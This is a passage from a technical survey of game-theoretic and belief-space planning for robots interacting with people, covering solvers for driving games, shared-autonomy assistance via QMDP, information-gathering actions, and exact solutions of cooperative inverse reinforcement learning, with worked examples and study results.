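The matrix $P_i$ describes how player $i$ reacts if the state drifts off the trajectory, and $\alpha_i$ is a change to the planned action. With $\eta = 1$ the players adopt the whole change, which often makes the algorithm diverge because the new trajectory leaves the region where the approximations hold. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed step, such as 0.01, typically works. A single-agent planner can reject any step that raises its cost, but in a game a step may lower one player's cost and raise another's. The algorithm therefore has no equivalent test and is not guaranteed to converge.

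The main benefit is that computation grows slowly with the size of the problem. With $N$ players and $n$ state variables, solving the Riccati equations at one time step takes work proportional to $N^3 n^3$. Going from two cars to three, with four state variables each, multiplies that work by about 11. On a grid with 50 cells per variable, the same change multiplies the number of states by 6.25 million.

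Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, a game with 14 state variables and a five-second horizon. Each iteration took less than 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, and the whole solution took less than a quarter of a second. They also ran the algorithm on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every 0.25 seconds with a ten-second horizon, starting each time from its previous solution, and needed less than 50 milliseconds per plan. When one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, the robot adjusted its path and kept its distance. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but not that the game predicted people well, because they describe a typical run and don't compare it with a simpler planner. They note that the game models the people as trying to avoid the robot, which may make the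 robot less cautious than it would be with a planner that doesn't use a game.

To test how much the starting guess matters, the researchers simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway. They ran the algorithm from 500 random sets of starting strategies, replacing six that did not converge. All but five of the trajectories fell into three groups, each with a different pattern of people making room for one another. In the other five, people came within half a metre of each other, although the costs penalised distances under one metre. The algorithm therefore usually finds a reasonable solution, but which one it finds depends on the starting strategies.

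A converged solution is an exact equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that it may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game. The robot's best action depends on how strongly the other players would react to a change in the state, and the approximation can get that strength wrong even if the trajectory is right. A single-agent planner doesn't have this problem because no other players react.

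Many vehicle models allow a change of variables that makes the dynamics exactly linear. For a simple wheeled robot, the software replaces heading and speed with velocities along two axes, and plans accelerations along those axes instead of turning and braking. The algorithm then has to approximate only the costs, so it can take larger steps. In simulations of an intersection, an overtaking manoeuvre and a roundabout, Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin found that this version converged faster and significantly more often. But the conversion back to steering commands divides by the robot's speed, so it fails when the robot stops. They add a cost to keep the planner away from zero speed, which could discourage a robot from stopping to yield.

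### Solving the optimality conditions directly

The iterative linear-quadratic method treats a near-collision as a cost, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Other solvers impose hard limits. They write down the conditions that each player's best plan must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and solve all players' conditions as one system. In the example with the stronger interaction, the person's conditions are

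$$2(v-3) + 3u - \mu = 0, \qquad v \ge 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad \mu v = 0$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is the rate at which her cost would fall if she could go below the limit. When the robot takes the right of way, $u = 3$, $v = 0$ and $\mu = 3$, so she would choose a negative $v$ if the limit allowed it. The even split and the outcome in which she goes first also satisfy the combined conditions, so a solver may return any of the three.

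The conditions can also hold at a plan that is worse than its neighbours. Suppose a robot is heading for a person who stands still, and moving a distance $y$ to one side has a cost of $y^2 + 4e^{-y^2}$. The first term penalises the detour and the second penalises closeness. The slope is zero at $y = 0$, where the cost is 4, because the cost is the same to the left and right. The slope is also zero at about 1.18 on either side, where the cost is 2.39. A solver that starts with the robot going straight ahead may never leave $y = 0$, even though it is the worst of the three points.

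In *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, Di and Lamperski (2020) check, after their algorithms finish, that each player's plan is a local minimum of that player's cost. One of their algorithms repeatedly adjusts each player's plan slightly to reduce that player's cost, then moves the combined plan to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. The computation per iteration grows linearly with the number of time steps.

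They prove that the algorithm converges to a nearby open-loop equilibrium if the game is *strongly monotone* there. Roughly, each player's cost must depend more strongly on its own action than on the interaction between the players. With an interaction term $kuv$, the two-driver game meets this condition only if $k$ is less than 2, which is true of the original example but not of the one with the stronger interaction. Strong monotonicity also rules out a second equilibrium in the region where it holds, so the guarantee is most useful in games where it is already clear who has the right of way.

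Shared limits also raise the question of who should give way. Suppose the two drivers still prefer 3 and have no interaction term, but must keep $u + v \le 4$. Any split of the 4 in which both values lie between 1 and 3 is an equilibrium. For example, if the person takes 2.5, the robot takes all of the remaining 1.5. Game theorists call these *generalised* Nash equilibria, because one player's choice limits what the other is allowed to do.

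A solver can choose among them by fixing the ratio between the players' multipliers for the shared limit. If the multipliers are equal, both drivers choose 2. If the robot's is three times the person's, the robot chooses 1.5 and the person 2.5, so the robot gives up three times as much. A designer can use this ratio to give the robot more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. However, any ratio, including equal multipliers, is an assumption about how people share that responsibility.

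### Measuring the equilibrium gap

Because solvers can stop early or in the wrong place, a designer needs a way to check the result. The equilibrium gap provides one. In terms of the two drivers' costs, it is

$$\text{gap}(u, v) = \max\Big\{J_R(u,v) - \min_{u'} J_R(u',v),\;\; J_H(u,v) - \min_{v'} J_H(u,v')\Big\}$$

The table applies this to the original two-driver example, with the interaction term $uv$. In all three outcomes the person plays her best response, so only the robot could gain by changing its action.

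| Outcome | Gap | Robot's cost | Person's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, (3, 1.5) | 0.5625 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 11.25 |
| Nash equilibrium, (2, 2) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Robot treats her as an obstacle, (1.5, 2.25) | 0.14 | 5.625 | 3.94 | 9.56 |

When the robot treats the person as an obstacle, it could lower its cost by about 0.14 by moving up from 1.5 to 1.875. This outcome is closer to equilibrium than the one in which the robot leads, but the robot's cost is 1.125 higher. It has the lowest total cost of the three, lower than the equilibrium. A small gap means that neither player has much reason to deviate, but we can infer little from it about how good the outcome is for either of them.

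The gap is also only as reliable as the search for a better plan. Software that searches only near the current plan can report a gap of zero even when a very different plan would have a much lower cost. For the robot that drives straight at someone, a test based on slopes finds no improvement, although swerving would reduce the robot's cost by 1.61.

### Searching widely and choosing on purpose

Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, avoid starting guesses. They build a graph for each vehicle, whose nodes are possible states and whose edges are one-second movements the vehicle can physically make. An outer search then combines the vehicles' paths step by step. For each combination, an inner search takes each vehicle in turn and looks for a better path for it while keeping the other vehicles' paths fixed. If it finds one, the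 algorithm discards that combination and any that would extend it.

The outer search considers the most promising combinations first, according to an overall objective set by the designer. For two cars, this can be a weighted sum of their costs:

$$J = \alpha J_1 + (1-\alpha) J_2$$

At a simulated intersection, the first car crossed first when $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, and the second car did otherwise. The designer can therefore set the priority by choosing $\alpha$, instead of leaving it to the starting guess. In a narrow overtaking scenario, a local solver kept the faster car behind the slower one, while the nested search found an equilibrium in which the faster car passed.

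The search takes much longer with more vehicles. On an open map with goals at the shortest distance tested, it took 3.3 seconds for two vehicles and 396 seconds for three. On a map with random obstacles, which leave fewer paths to consider, it took 0.05 seconds for two and 15 seconds for three. Building the graph for one overtaking scenario took several hours, although a robot can reuse a graph.

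Engle and colleagues prove that the search returns the best equilibrium anywhere on the graph. However, their definition of equilibrium compares a vehicle's path with every other path of the same length from the same start, while the inner search considers only those that also end in exactly the same state. The search can therefore accept a path for a car that would do better by finishing in another lane. The proof needs this restriction. If a better first segment ends in the same state as the original, the vehicle can follow it and then continue as before, so the algorithm can safely discard the original path. The guarantee also covers only open-loop plans, and the researchers leave to future work a proof that their graphs can approximate continuous motion as closely as desired.

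Finding the best equilibrium helps only if everyone else follows it too. When Engle and colleagues had simulated vehicles follow plans from different equilibria, most tests led to collisions. The vehicles still collided in almost all scenarios when each one replanned at every step and chose the equilibrium it ranked highest. Frequent replanning therefore didn't solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, even between vehicles that all ran the same search. This is a severe test, though, because each vehicle kept choosing by its own ranking.

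A robot that can't tell which equilibrium the person has in mind can sometimes postpone the choice. In a *contingency game*, it plans one set of initial actions and a separate continuation for each possibility. Suppose the robot will soon learn whether to drive at a speed of 3 or 0, considers both equally likely, and incurs a penalty equal to the square of any change in speed. Starting at 1.5 gives a penalty of 2.25 either way, while starting at 3 gives an average penalty of 4.5. The plan works only if the person's intention becomes clear before the robot has to commit.

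### Learning the other player's best response

Most of these solvers need the other player's objective, which a robot rarely has. Rabbani and colleagues replace it with a learned response map. Their solver looks for a pair of plans in which the robot's plan is optimal with the other player's plan held fixed, and the other player's plan matches the map.

Keeping these requirements separate leaves out the influence term, so the solver would find the Nash plan of 2 in the original two-driver example. It would find the leader's plan of 3 if the software inserted the map into the robot's cost before minimising.

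Rabbani and colleagues trained a neural network on 27,067 trajectories and tested it in 1,200 simulated two-car racing situations, all starting with the cars close together. They compared it with iterated best response and with DGSQP, a solver that works on both players' optimality conditions at once. Both had full access to the other car's objective. The times and collision figures cover only runs in which the solver reported a solution. The last column gives the share of those runs that broke the required safety distance.

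| Method | Solved | Median time | 95th-percentile time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |
| Iterated best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| DGSQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |

Iterated best response was the fastest and solved the most cases, even though it is not guaranteed to converge in general. The learned map was less reliable, but it did not need the other car's objective. When it failed, the solver nearly always reported that no plan satisfied all the conditions. The plans cover only half a second, so a median solve time of 0.84 seconds is too slow for live use, though the researchers had not optimised their code. They recommend wider safety margins for robots that rely on a learned map.

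They state that any solution is a local open-loop equilibrium if the map is exact, but their proof relies on first-order conditions for the robot. A robot heading straight for someone can also satisfy those conditions, so a designer should also check that the robot's plan is a local minimum. If the map is imperfect, the solution is only approximately an equilibrium, and its quality depends on how well the training data cover the situation.

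### A bound on the distance from a feedback equilibrium

Varga and colleagues approximate a feedback equilibrium with repeated open-loop games, which can include hard limits. The robot replans continually, and each short game ends with a penalty on the final state. They tune the horizon and these penalties to bring the resulting controller as close as possible to satisfying the Riccati equations of an infinite-horizon feedback game. In an example with two state variables, the largest deviation from the exact feedback path was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for an earlier method that tunes only the horizon. With four variables, the deviations were 0.027 and 0.051, respectively.

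They also prove an upper bound on this deviation:

$$\|x_{\text{MPC}}(t) - x_{\text{FNE}}(t)\| \le C(t)\,\|x_0\| \sum_i \|B_i\,\Delta K_i\|$$

Here $x_{\text{MPC}}$ is the path under their controller, $x_{\text{FNE}}$ is the path in the feedback Nash equilibrium, and $x_0$ is the starting state. $\Delta K_i$ is the difference between player $i$'s feedback gains in the two solutions, and $B_i$ describes how that player's actions affect the state. The factor $C(t)$ depends on how quickly the two systems settle and eventually falls to zero. In the two-variable example, the bound peaked at 0.0155, fairly close to the actual maximum of 0.010. In the four-variable example, it peaked at 0.371, almost 14 times the actual maximum.

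The bound limits the distance between two paths, not the equilibrium gap. In the two-driver example, the outcome when the robot treats the person as an obstacle is half as far from the Nash equilibrium as the outcome when the robot leads, and has a quarter of the gap. In other games the relationship depends on the costs, so a short distance does not guarantee a small gap.

The bound holds from any starting state, but only for linear-quadratic games without hard limits, and only if both controllers are stable. It also assumes that both players follow the approximate controller, which a person would have no reason to do. Calculating the bound requires the exact feedback gains, so a designer must first solve the game that the method approximates. Hard limits make the approximation necessary, but Varga and colleagues have no bound for games with such limits. In their one example with hard limits,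 the controller stayed within its limits on position and speed, but they did not measure how far its path was from the constrained feedback equilibrium.

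## Acting without knowing what the person wants

Sensors can measure another car's position and speed, but *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) points out that an automated car can only infer the other driver's intentions or aggressiveness. Treating the person's reward parameters $\theta_H$ as hidden turns the game into a POMDP, which designers usually approximate rather than solve exactly. The robot can plan for its best estimate of $\theta_H$, assume that it will know $\theta_H$ after the next step, or give itself a bonus for actions that reveal $\theta_H$.

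### Why planning over beliefs is hard

The lowest expected cost from a state $x$ and belief $b$ about $\theta_H$ satisfies

$$V^*(x,b) = \min_{u_R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,C_R(x,u_R,u_H;\theta_H) + V^*(x',b')\,\big]$$

where $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. The new belief depends on what the person does next, so the planner has to work out what the robot would believe, and then do, after each possible response. With ten robot actions and five possible responses, there are 50 branches at each step and over 300 million after five steps. In return, the solution puts the right value on information. If an action makes the person's next move more revealing, the robot can make better decisions later, and this lowers the action's expected cost.

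Helping a person whose goal is unknown is hard even when the assistant can only suggest actions for the user to accept or reject. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites a result by Fern and Tadepalli that choosing the best suggestions is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. However, a simple greedy rule loses only a bounded amount compared with the best policy.

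How much a robot can gain from learning about people depends on how much their differences matter. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, estimated this gain for a car changing lanes on a freeway, using a simple model of the other drivers. A planner that knew every driver's hidden traits performed significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were the same. The gap is an upper limit on what inference could add to the second planner, because a car that has to learn drivers' traits by watching them can't do better than one that already knows them.

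### Planning for the best estimate

The simplest shortcut separates learning from planning. The robot updates its belief about $\theta_H$ with the Boltzmann-rational model, then plans as if the most probable value were certain.

The update needs some care because the robot sees only the first part of what the person is doing, while the model gives probabilities for complete sequences of actions. Dragan describes a method that adds up the probabilities of all the ways she might continue:

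$$P(\mathbf{u}_H^{0:t} \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H) = \int P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H)\, d\mathbf{u}_H^{t+1:T}$$

If $\theta_H$ is the object she is reaching for, the robot can approximate this integral using only her most efficient continuation. The more her movement so far lengthens the path to an object, the less probable that object becomes. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between a cup and a bowl, and her movement makes the path to the cup 2 cm longer than the direct path and the path to the bowl 12 cm longer. If the model subtracts 0.1 from the exponent for each extra centimetre, the cup is now $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as probable as the bowl, which gives it a probability of 73%.

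This calculation can go wrong when the robot and the person move the same arm. If the robot moves the arm towards the cup and counts that movement as evidence of the person's goal, it becomes more confident in its own guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief only on the user's joystick commands. The model also assumes that the user is simply pursuing her goal, but someone deliberately teaching the robot may move differently.

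A robot that plans only for the most probable goal can choose a poor action even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose it is 60% sure that the person wants the cup and 40% sure that she wants the bowl. Heading for the cup carries no penalty if she wants the cup and a penalty of 10 if she wants the bowl, so the expected penalty is 4. Moving to a point between the two carries a penalty of only 2 either way, but the robot heads for the cup because its plan ignores the chance that she wants the bowl. Many systems reduce this risk by waiting to help until one goal is probable enough, but by then the person may have done most of the task herself.

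### Assuming that the uncertainty will vanish

*QMDP*, also called hindsight optimization, uses the whole belief but ignores how it will change. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied it to *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm and the robot helps. Let $Q_g(x, u_R)$ be the cost of taking an action now and then behaving as well as possible with full knowledge that the goal is $g$. QMDP averages these costs over the goals,

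$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(x,b,u_R) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u_R)$$

and chooses the action with the lowest average. In the example with the cup and the bowl, it moves to the point between them.

QMDP replaces the tree of beliefs with one single-agent problem per goal. Javdani and colleagues simplified these problems by assuming that the user would let go of the joystick and let the robot finish. With a simple penalty based on distance, each problem could then be solved with a formula, and the robot could update its belief and choose a new action 50 times a second.

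The resulting estimate of the cost is never too high. Take any policy $\pi$ for a robot that does not know the goal. If the goal turns out to be $g$, this policy costs at least $V_g(x)$, the lowest cost for a robot that knew the goal from the start. The same holds for every other goal, so the average cost of $\pi$ is at least the average of the $V_g(x)$. Since this is true of the best policy too,

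$$\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(x) \;\le\; V^*(x,b)$$

The two sides differ because a robot that knows the goal can use a different policy for each one, while a robot that doesn't must act the same way for every goal until the person's behaviour tells them apart.

QMDP never chooses an action in order to learn the person's goal, because it assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next step whatever it does. In this constructed example, a robot must choose between two equally likely goals. Committing to one is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 0.5 on average. Asking the person always gets a correct answer but carries a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. Waiting for one step carries a penalty of 0.05, and the person gives no sign of her goal unless the robot asks. The table shows the value of each action under four planners, where higher is better.

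| Action | Plans for one goal as if certain | Expects to learn nothing more | QMDP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | **1** | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.9** |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.95** | 0.85 |

QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.95 because it assumes the robot will know the goal one step later. After that step, the belief is still even, so the calculation gives the same result and the robot waits again. This can repeat forever, and after ten steps the robot has lost 0.5. An exact planner assigns waiting a value of only 0.85 because the robot would still have to ask afterwards. The planner that assumes the robot will learn nothing more makes the opposite mistake and commits at once. Javdani and colleagues describe an earlier system by Kris Hauser that planned on this assumption, although it updated its belief and replanned as it went.

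Waiting would be the right choice if the person soon revealed her goal. If each step reveals it with probability $q$, waiting until the goal is known has an expected value of $1 - 0.05/q$, which is better than asking when $q$ is above 50%. The argument for QMDP in shared autonomy is that a person steering an arm constantly provides information. Javdani and colleagues add that people probably find it frustrating when a robot treats them as a source of answers. Their argument is convincing for a person using a joystick, but less so for a driver waiting at an intersection to see what the robot car does.

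### Faster help that people did not always prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared QMDP with systems that predict a goal first and then help with it. In the two joystick tasks, they compared it with *blending*, which mixes the user's command with the robot's own movement and gives the robot's movement more weight as the robot's hand gets closer to an object. The researchers planned for each participant to use every method, but one person in the feeding study missed blending because the robot's finger broke.

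| Task | Participants | QMDP compared with predicting first | Participants' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp one of three objects | 10 | Faster (p = 0.006), with less joystick input (p = 0.021) | Leaned towards blending, but not significantly |
| Spear one of three bites of food | 23, of whom one could not complete the tasks | Faster, with less joystick input (both p < 0.001) | Ranked QMDP higher (p = 0.006) |
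| Wrap gifts next to a robot | 28, of whom two did not follow the instructions | Slower (p = 0.032), but less time with hands too close (p = 0.027) | No significant effect of the method |

The grasping result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to prefer the faster method. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP). Participants knew they were faster with QMDP, but they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One disliked the feeling that the arm "has a mind of its own". Some who preferred QMDP let the arm do most of the work and only corrected it, while those who preferred blending often steered against QMDP's help. The study had ten participants, all experienced in robotics, so it can't establish which method people prefer, but it is a good reason to ask them rather than infer their preference from task time.

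In the feeding task, the joystick could move the arm in only two of its six directions at a time, so users had to switch between modes. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, and this came at the start, when the user's choice of bite was still unclear. QMDP began turning the fork immediately because all three bites required it. Blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, longer than the average QMDP trial (18.5 seconds). This may explain why participants accepted less control in this task.

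The feeding study also tested steering the arm without help and a fully autonomous arm that chose the bite itself. The autonomous arm was the fastest of the four, yet participants tended to prefer steering without help, though the difference was not significant. One participant complained that the autonomous arm ignored the marshmallow they wanted. All the participants were able-bodied, and people who depend on such an arm every day may weigh effort against control differently.

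In the gift-wrapping study, a robot stamped four boxes while the participant tied a ribbon around each. The predict-first robot chose a box as soon as it was 50% confident about which one the participant was heading for, and did not reconsider. The QMDP robot kept revising its choice. Its hand never came within 8 cm of the participant's, whereas the predict-first robot's hand was that close 0.44% of the time.

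The QMDP robot took 65.9 seconds on average to finish the task, compared with 60.6 for the predict-first robot and 58.6 for one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The other two robots used a different motion planner that produced faster movements, so these times don't isolate the effect of QMDP. Participants gave lower ratings when they had a near-collision, but once the researchers accounted for that, the method made no significant difference to the ratings.

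### Stuck at the wrong object

User studies cover only a few arrangements of objects. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used simulation to search for failures of the QMDP system, with 10,000 scenarios per run. Their algorithm keeps the slowest scenario it finds for each combination of features, such as the distance between two bottles and how far the user's path strays from a straight line. It then makes small changes to those scenarios to find more.

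Some failures were predictable, such as the robot going to the wrong bottle because the user's commands were very noisy. But the robot also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood close behind the other. The user steered towards the far bottle, and the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The cost function drops near an object to help the user line up the hand, so the software treats the hand being near a bottle as evidence that the user wants it. The simulated user also gave weaker commands as the hand approached her next waypoint, so the robot's pull towards the near bottle could cancel them out. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the robot reached the right bottle. A real user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but she would be working against the robot. Some participants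 in the feeding study may have had a milder version of this problem, since the arm kept returning to a slightly wrong position when they tried to fine-tune it.

This failure differs from endless waiting because the robot is confident and wrong. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest allowing for the user changing her mind. With two goals and a 1% chance of a switch at each step, the robot's confidence before each new command cannot exceed 99%, so a few clear commands can reverse it. They also suggest penalising actions that make the robot very sure of a single goal.

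Blending can cause collisions. If the user steers around one side of an obstacle and the robot around the other, the average of the two safe movements can hit the obstacle. The researchers found such collisions in their simulations, even with a nearly perfect user.

### Adding a bonus for information

Watching people teaches a robot nothing if everyone behaves the same way. An attentive driver and a distracted one may both keep their speed while the car in the next lane stays where it is. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore had the robot car choose actions that would make different drivers react differently. Dragan gives the objective as

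$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\; R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R; \hat\theta_H)\big) + \lambda\big(H(b) - \mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big)$$

The first term is the car's reward if its current estimate $\hat\theta_H$ is right. The second is a bonus for the expected fall in *entropy*, $H$, which measures how uncertain a belief is. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the amount of reward the car will give up for each bit of information. To keep the belief small, the researchers sorted drivers into a few styles instead of tracking every possible reward function. The car began to edge towards the other driver's lane, or inch forward at a four-way stop, because it expected attentive drivers to brake and distracted ones to carry on.

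In this constructed example, an attentive driver brakes at such a nudge with probability 0.9 and a distracted driver with probability 0.2. The car assigns equal probability to both types, so its uncertainty about the driver's type is 1 bit.

| Driver's reaction | Probability | Belief that she is attentive | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| Keeps her speed | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 bits |

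The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits. If nudging lowers the car's reward by 0.2, the car nudges when $\lambda$ is above about 0.5. If the car already assigned a 95% probability to the driver being attentive, the expected gain would be only about 0.09 bits. The bonus therefore shrinks as the car's estimate becomes more certain.

The bonus rewards every bit of information equally, even if it doesn't help the car choose a better action. Suppose that merging is worth 3 if the driver is attentive and −10 if she is distracted, and not merging is worth 0. Without a nudge, merging is worth −3.5 on average, so the car stays in its lane. If it nudges and she brakes, merging is worth about 0.64, so the car merges. The nudge adds 0.35 on average, which is more than the 0.2 penalty for nudging. Now suppose that merging in front of a distracted driver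 is worth −20. Even after she brakes, merging is worth about −1.2, so the car stays in its lane however she responds. The nudge still yields 0.40 bits, so a car with $\lambda = 1$ still nudges despite the 0.2 penalty, although the information can't change its decision. A POMDP solution would nudge only in the first case.

Sadigh and her co-authors compared this method with passive observation in simulation and in a user study. They report that choosing actions to nudge people gave significantly better estimates of their internal state than only watching them. But as the merging example shows, a better estimate does not always lead to better decisions, and drivers may not like a car that tests them.

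*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that a simulated car could use what it learned from probing to improve overall performance and the other driver's experience, compared with a car that learned passively. The simulation calculates the driver's experience, so the result does not show how real people feel about being probed. The paper describes its probing objective as heuristic and suggests learning a more efficient one for each kind of scenario.

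They also point out that their model of the person does not change over time. This could be a serious limitation on real roads, where drivers may learn that a nudge is often a test. If attentive drivers came to brake at only 30% of nudges, while distracted drivers still braked at 20%, the expected information gain in the example would fall from 0.40 bits to about 0.01.

### Moving the computation into training

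Training a policy in advance also avoids planning over beliefs while a person waits. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a system that teaches people to fly racing drones. The hidden quantity is the learner's skill instead of her goal. The learner wants to fly well now, while the coach's objective is how well she will fly without help, so the two have different rewards in the game. At each moment the coach decides how much to mix an expert's commands with hers.

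The researchers turned this game into a POMDP by fixing two rules for a simulated learner. Her choices are Boltzmann-rational and become more reliable as her skill increases, and her skill changes with certain probabilities after each success or failure. They then trained the coach by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it the learner's true skill. With a real learner, the coach updates a belief over a finite set of skill levels and gives the trained policy an estimate based on that belief. It does not need to search a tree of future beliefs, so most of the computation is done before the learner starts flying.

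This saves time but relies on an assumption similar to QMDP's. The coach was always given the learner's skill during training, so it gained nothing by trying actions to reveal it. A coach trained on beliefs about the learner's skill could learn to try such actions, but its policy would have to cover every possible belief, not just every skill level.

Wang and colleagues tested the coach with 33 people in a drone-racing simulator. After 40 minutes of training, lap times fell by an average of 27.9% with their coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other coaching methods. But the methods differed in how they decided when to help, so the result supports the coaching system as a whole and does not show how much performance the coach lost by planning with an estimate instead of the full belief.

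## Solving the game exactly when person and robot share an objective

Researchers have gone further in solving the assistance game exactly than any other game with hidden objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), defines this game with reward parameters $\theta$ drawn from a distribution that both players know, though only the person sees their values. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot receives the same reward as the person, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

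QMDP treats the person as part of the environment, whereas an exact solution treats her as a player who may choose an action partly to inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why this difference matters with an example in which a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignores the robot, she makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

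Suppose that $\theta = 0.49$ and the robot expects an expert. If the person makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so in that range she has a reason not to give the expert demonstration that the robot assumes.

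### Two players as one planner

Problems in which several players share a reward but have different information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because $\theta$ is the only private information and never changes. The person sees everything the robot sees, so she can work out its belief, and neither player needs to track further layers of beliefs about beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief, plus $\theta$ in the person's case.

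The proof turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible objective, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person takes the action the rule assigns to her own objective, which gives the coordinator evidence about $\theta$.

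Ordinary POMDP software can then solve the game, but the coordinator has a very large number of actions to choose from. If the person has $|A_H|$ actions, the robot has $|A_R|$ and there are $|\Theta|$ possible objectives, the number is

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

With three actions each, that makes 27 for two objectives and 2,187 for six.

The reduction also requires the two players to have identical rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't apply to their drone coach, whose objective differs from the learner's. The reduction computes both policies together, as if a designer could program the person as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible, but suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers.

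### Computing the person's choice inside the plan

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the person's rules from the search. A robot plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a_R$ and a continuation $v(a_H)$ for each action $a_H$ the person might take in response. Value iteration, a standard POMDP method, builds these plans backwards from the last step. For each plan it stores $\alpha_\sigma(x,\theta)$, the total reward the plan earns from world state $x$ if the objective is $\theta$.

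When the algorithm evaluates a new plan, it therefore already knows how the robot will continue after each human action. The person knows $\theta$, so the algorithm can calculate what each action is worth to her:

$$Q_H(x,\theta,a_H,\sigma) = \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x, a_H, a_R)\;\alpha_{v(a_H)}(x',\theta)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of reaching the next state $x'$. The modified update assumes that she takes the best of these actions:

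$$\alpha_\sigma(x,\theta) = R(x,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a_H} Q_H(x,\theta,a_H,\sigma)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The planner has only the robot's own actions left to choose from, so in the example with six objectives the number of choices falls from 2,187 to three.

Malik and colleagues illustrate the method with a cooking game. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread. Soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At each step, the person and the robot each add one portion of an ingredient or add nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants, and 0 otherwise.

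Suppose the game has two steps. The robot plans to add meat in the first step, then bread if the person added nothing in that step or tomatoes if she added anything. The table gives the value of each of her first actions, ignoring discounting and assuming she plays the second step as well as possible.

| Her first action | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
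| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The update takes the highest value in each column. A person who wants a sandwich adds nothing, and one who wants soup adds tomatoes or bread. The coordinator would have considered all 16 rules that assign one of the four actions to each meal.

Leaving out the other rules doesn't change the solution. The value of a plan under the belief $b$ is $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(x,\theta)$, and each term depends only on what the person does under that one objective. The algorithm can therefore find the person's best action for each objective separately. The rule that combines these actions does at least as well as any other under every objective, and therefore under every belief. With three human actions and six objectives, the algorithm compares 18 values instead of 729 rules.

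Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a computer with 16 GB of memory, using a version with two ingredients, which gave each player three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
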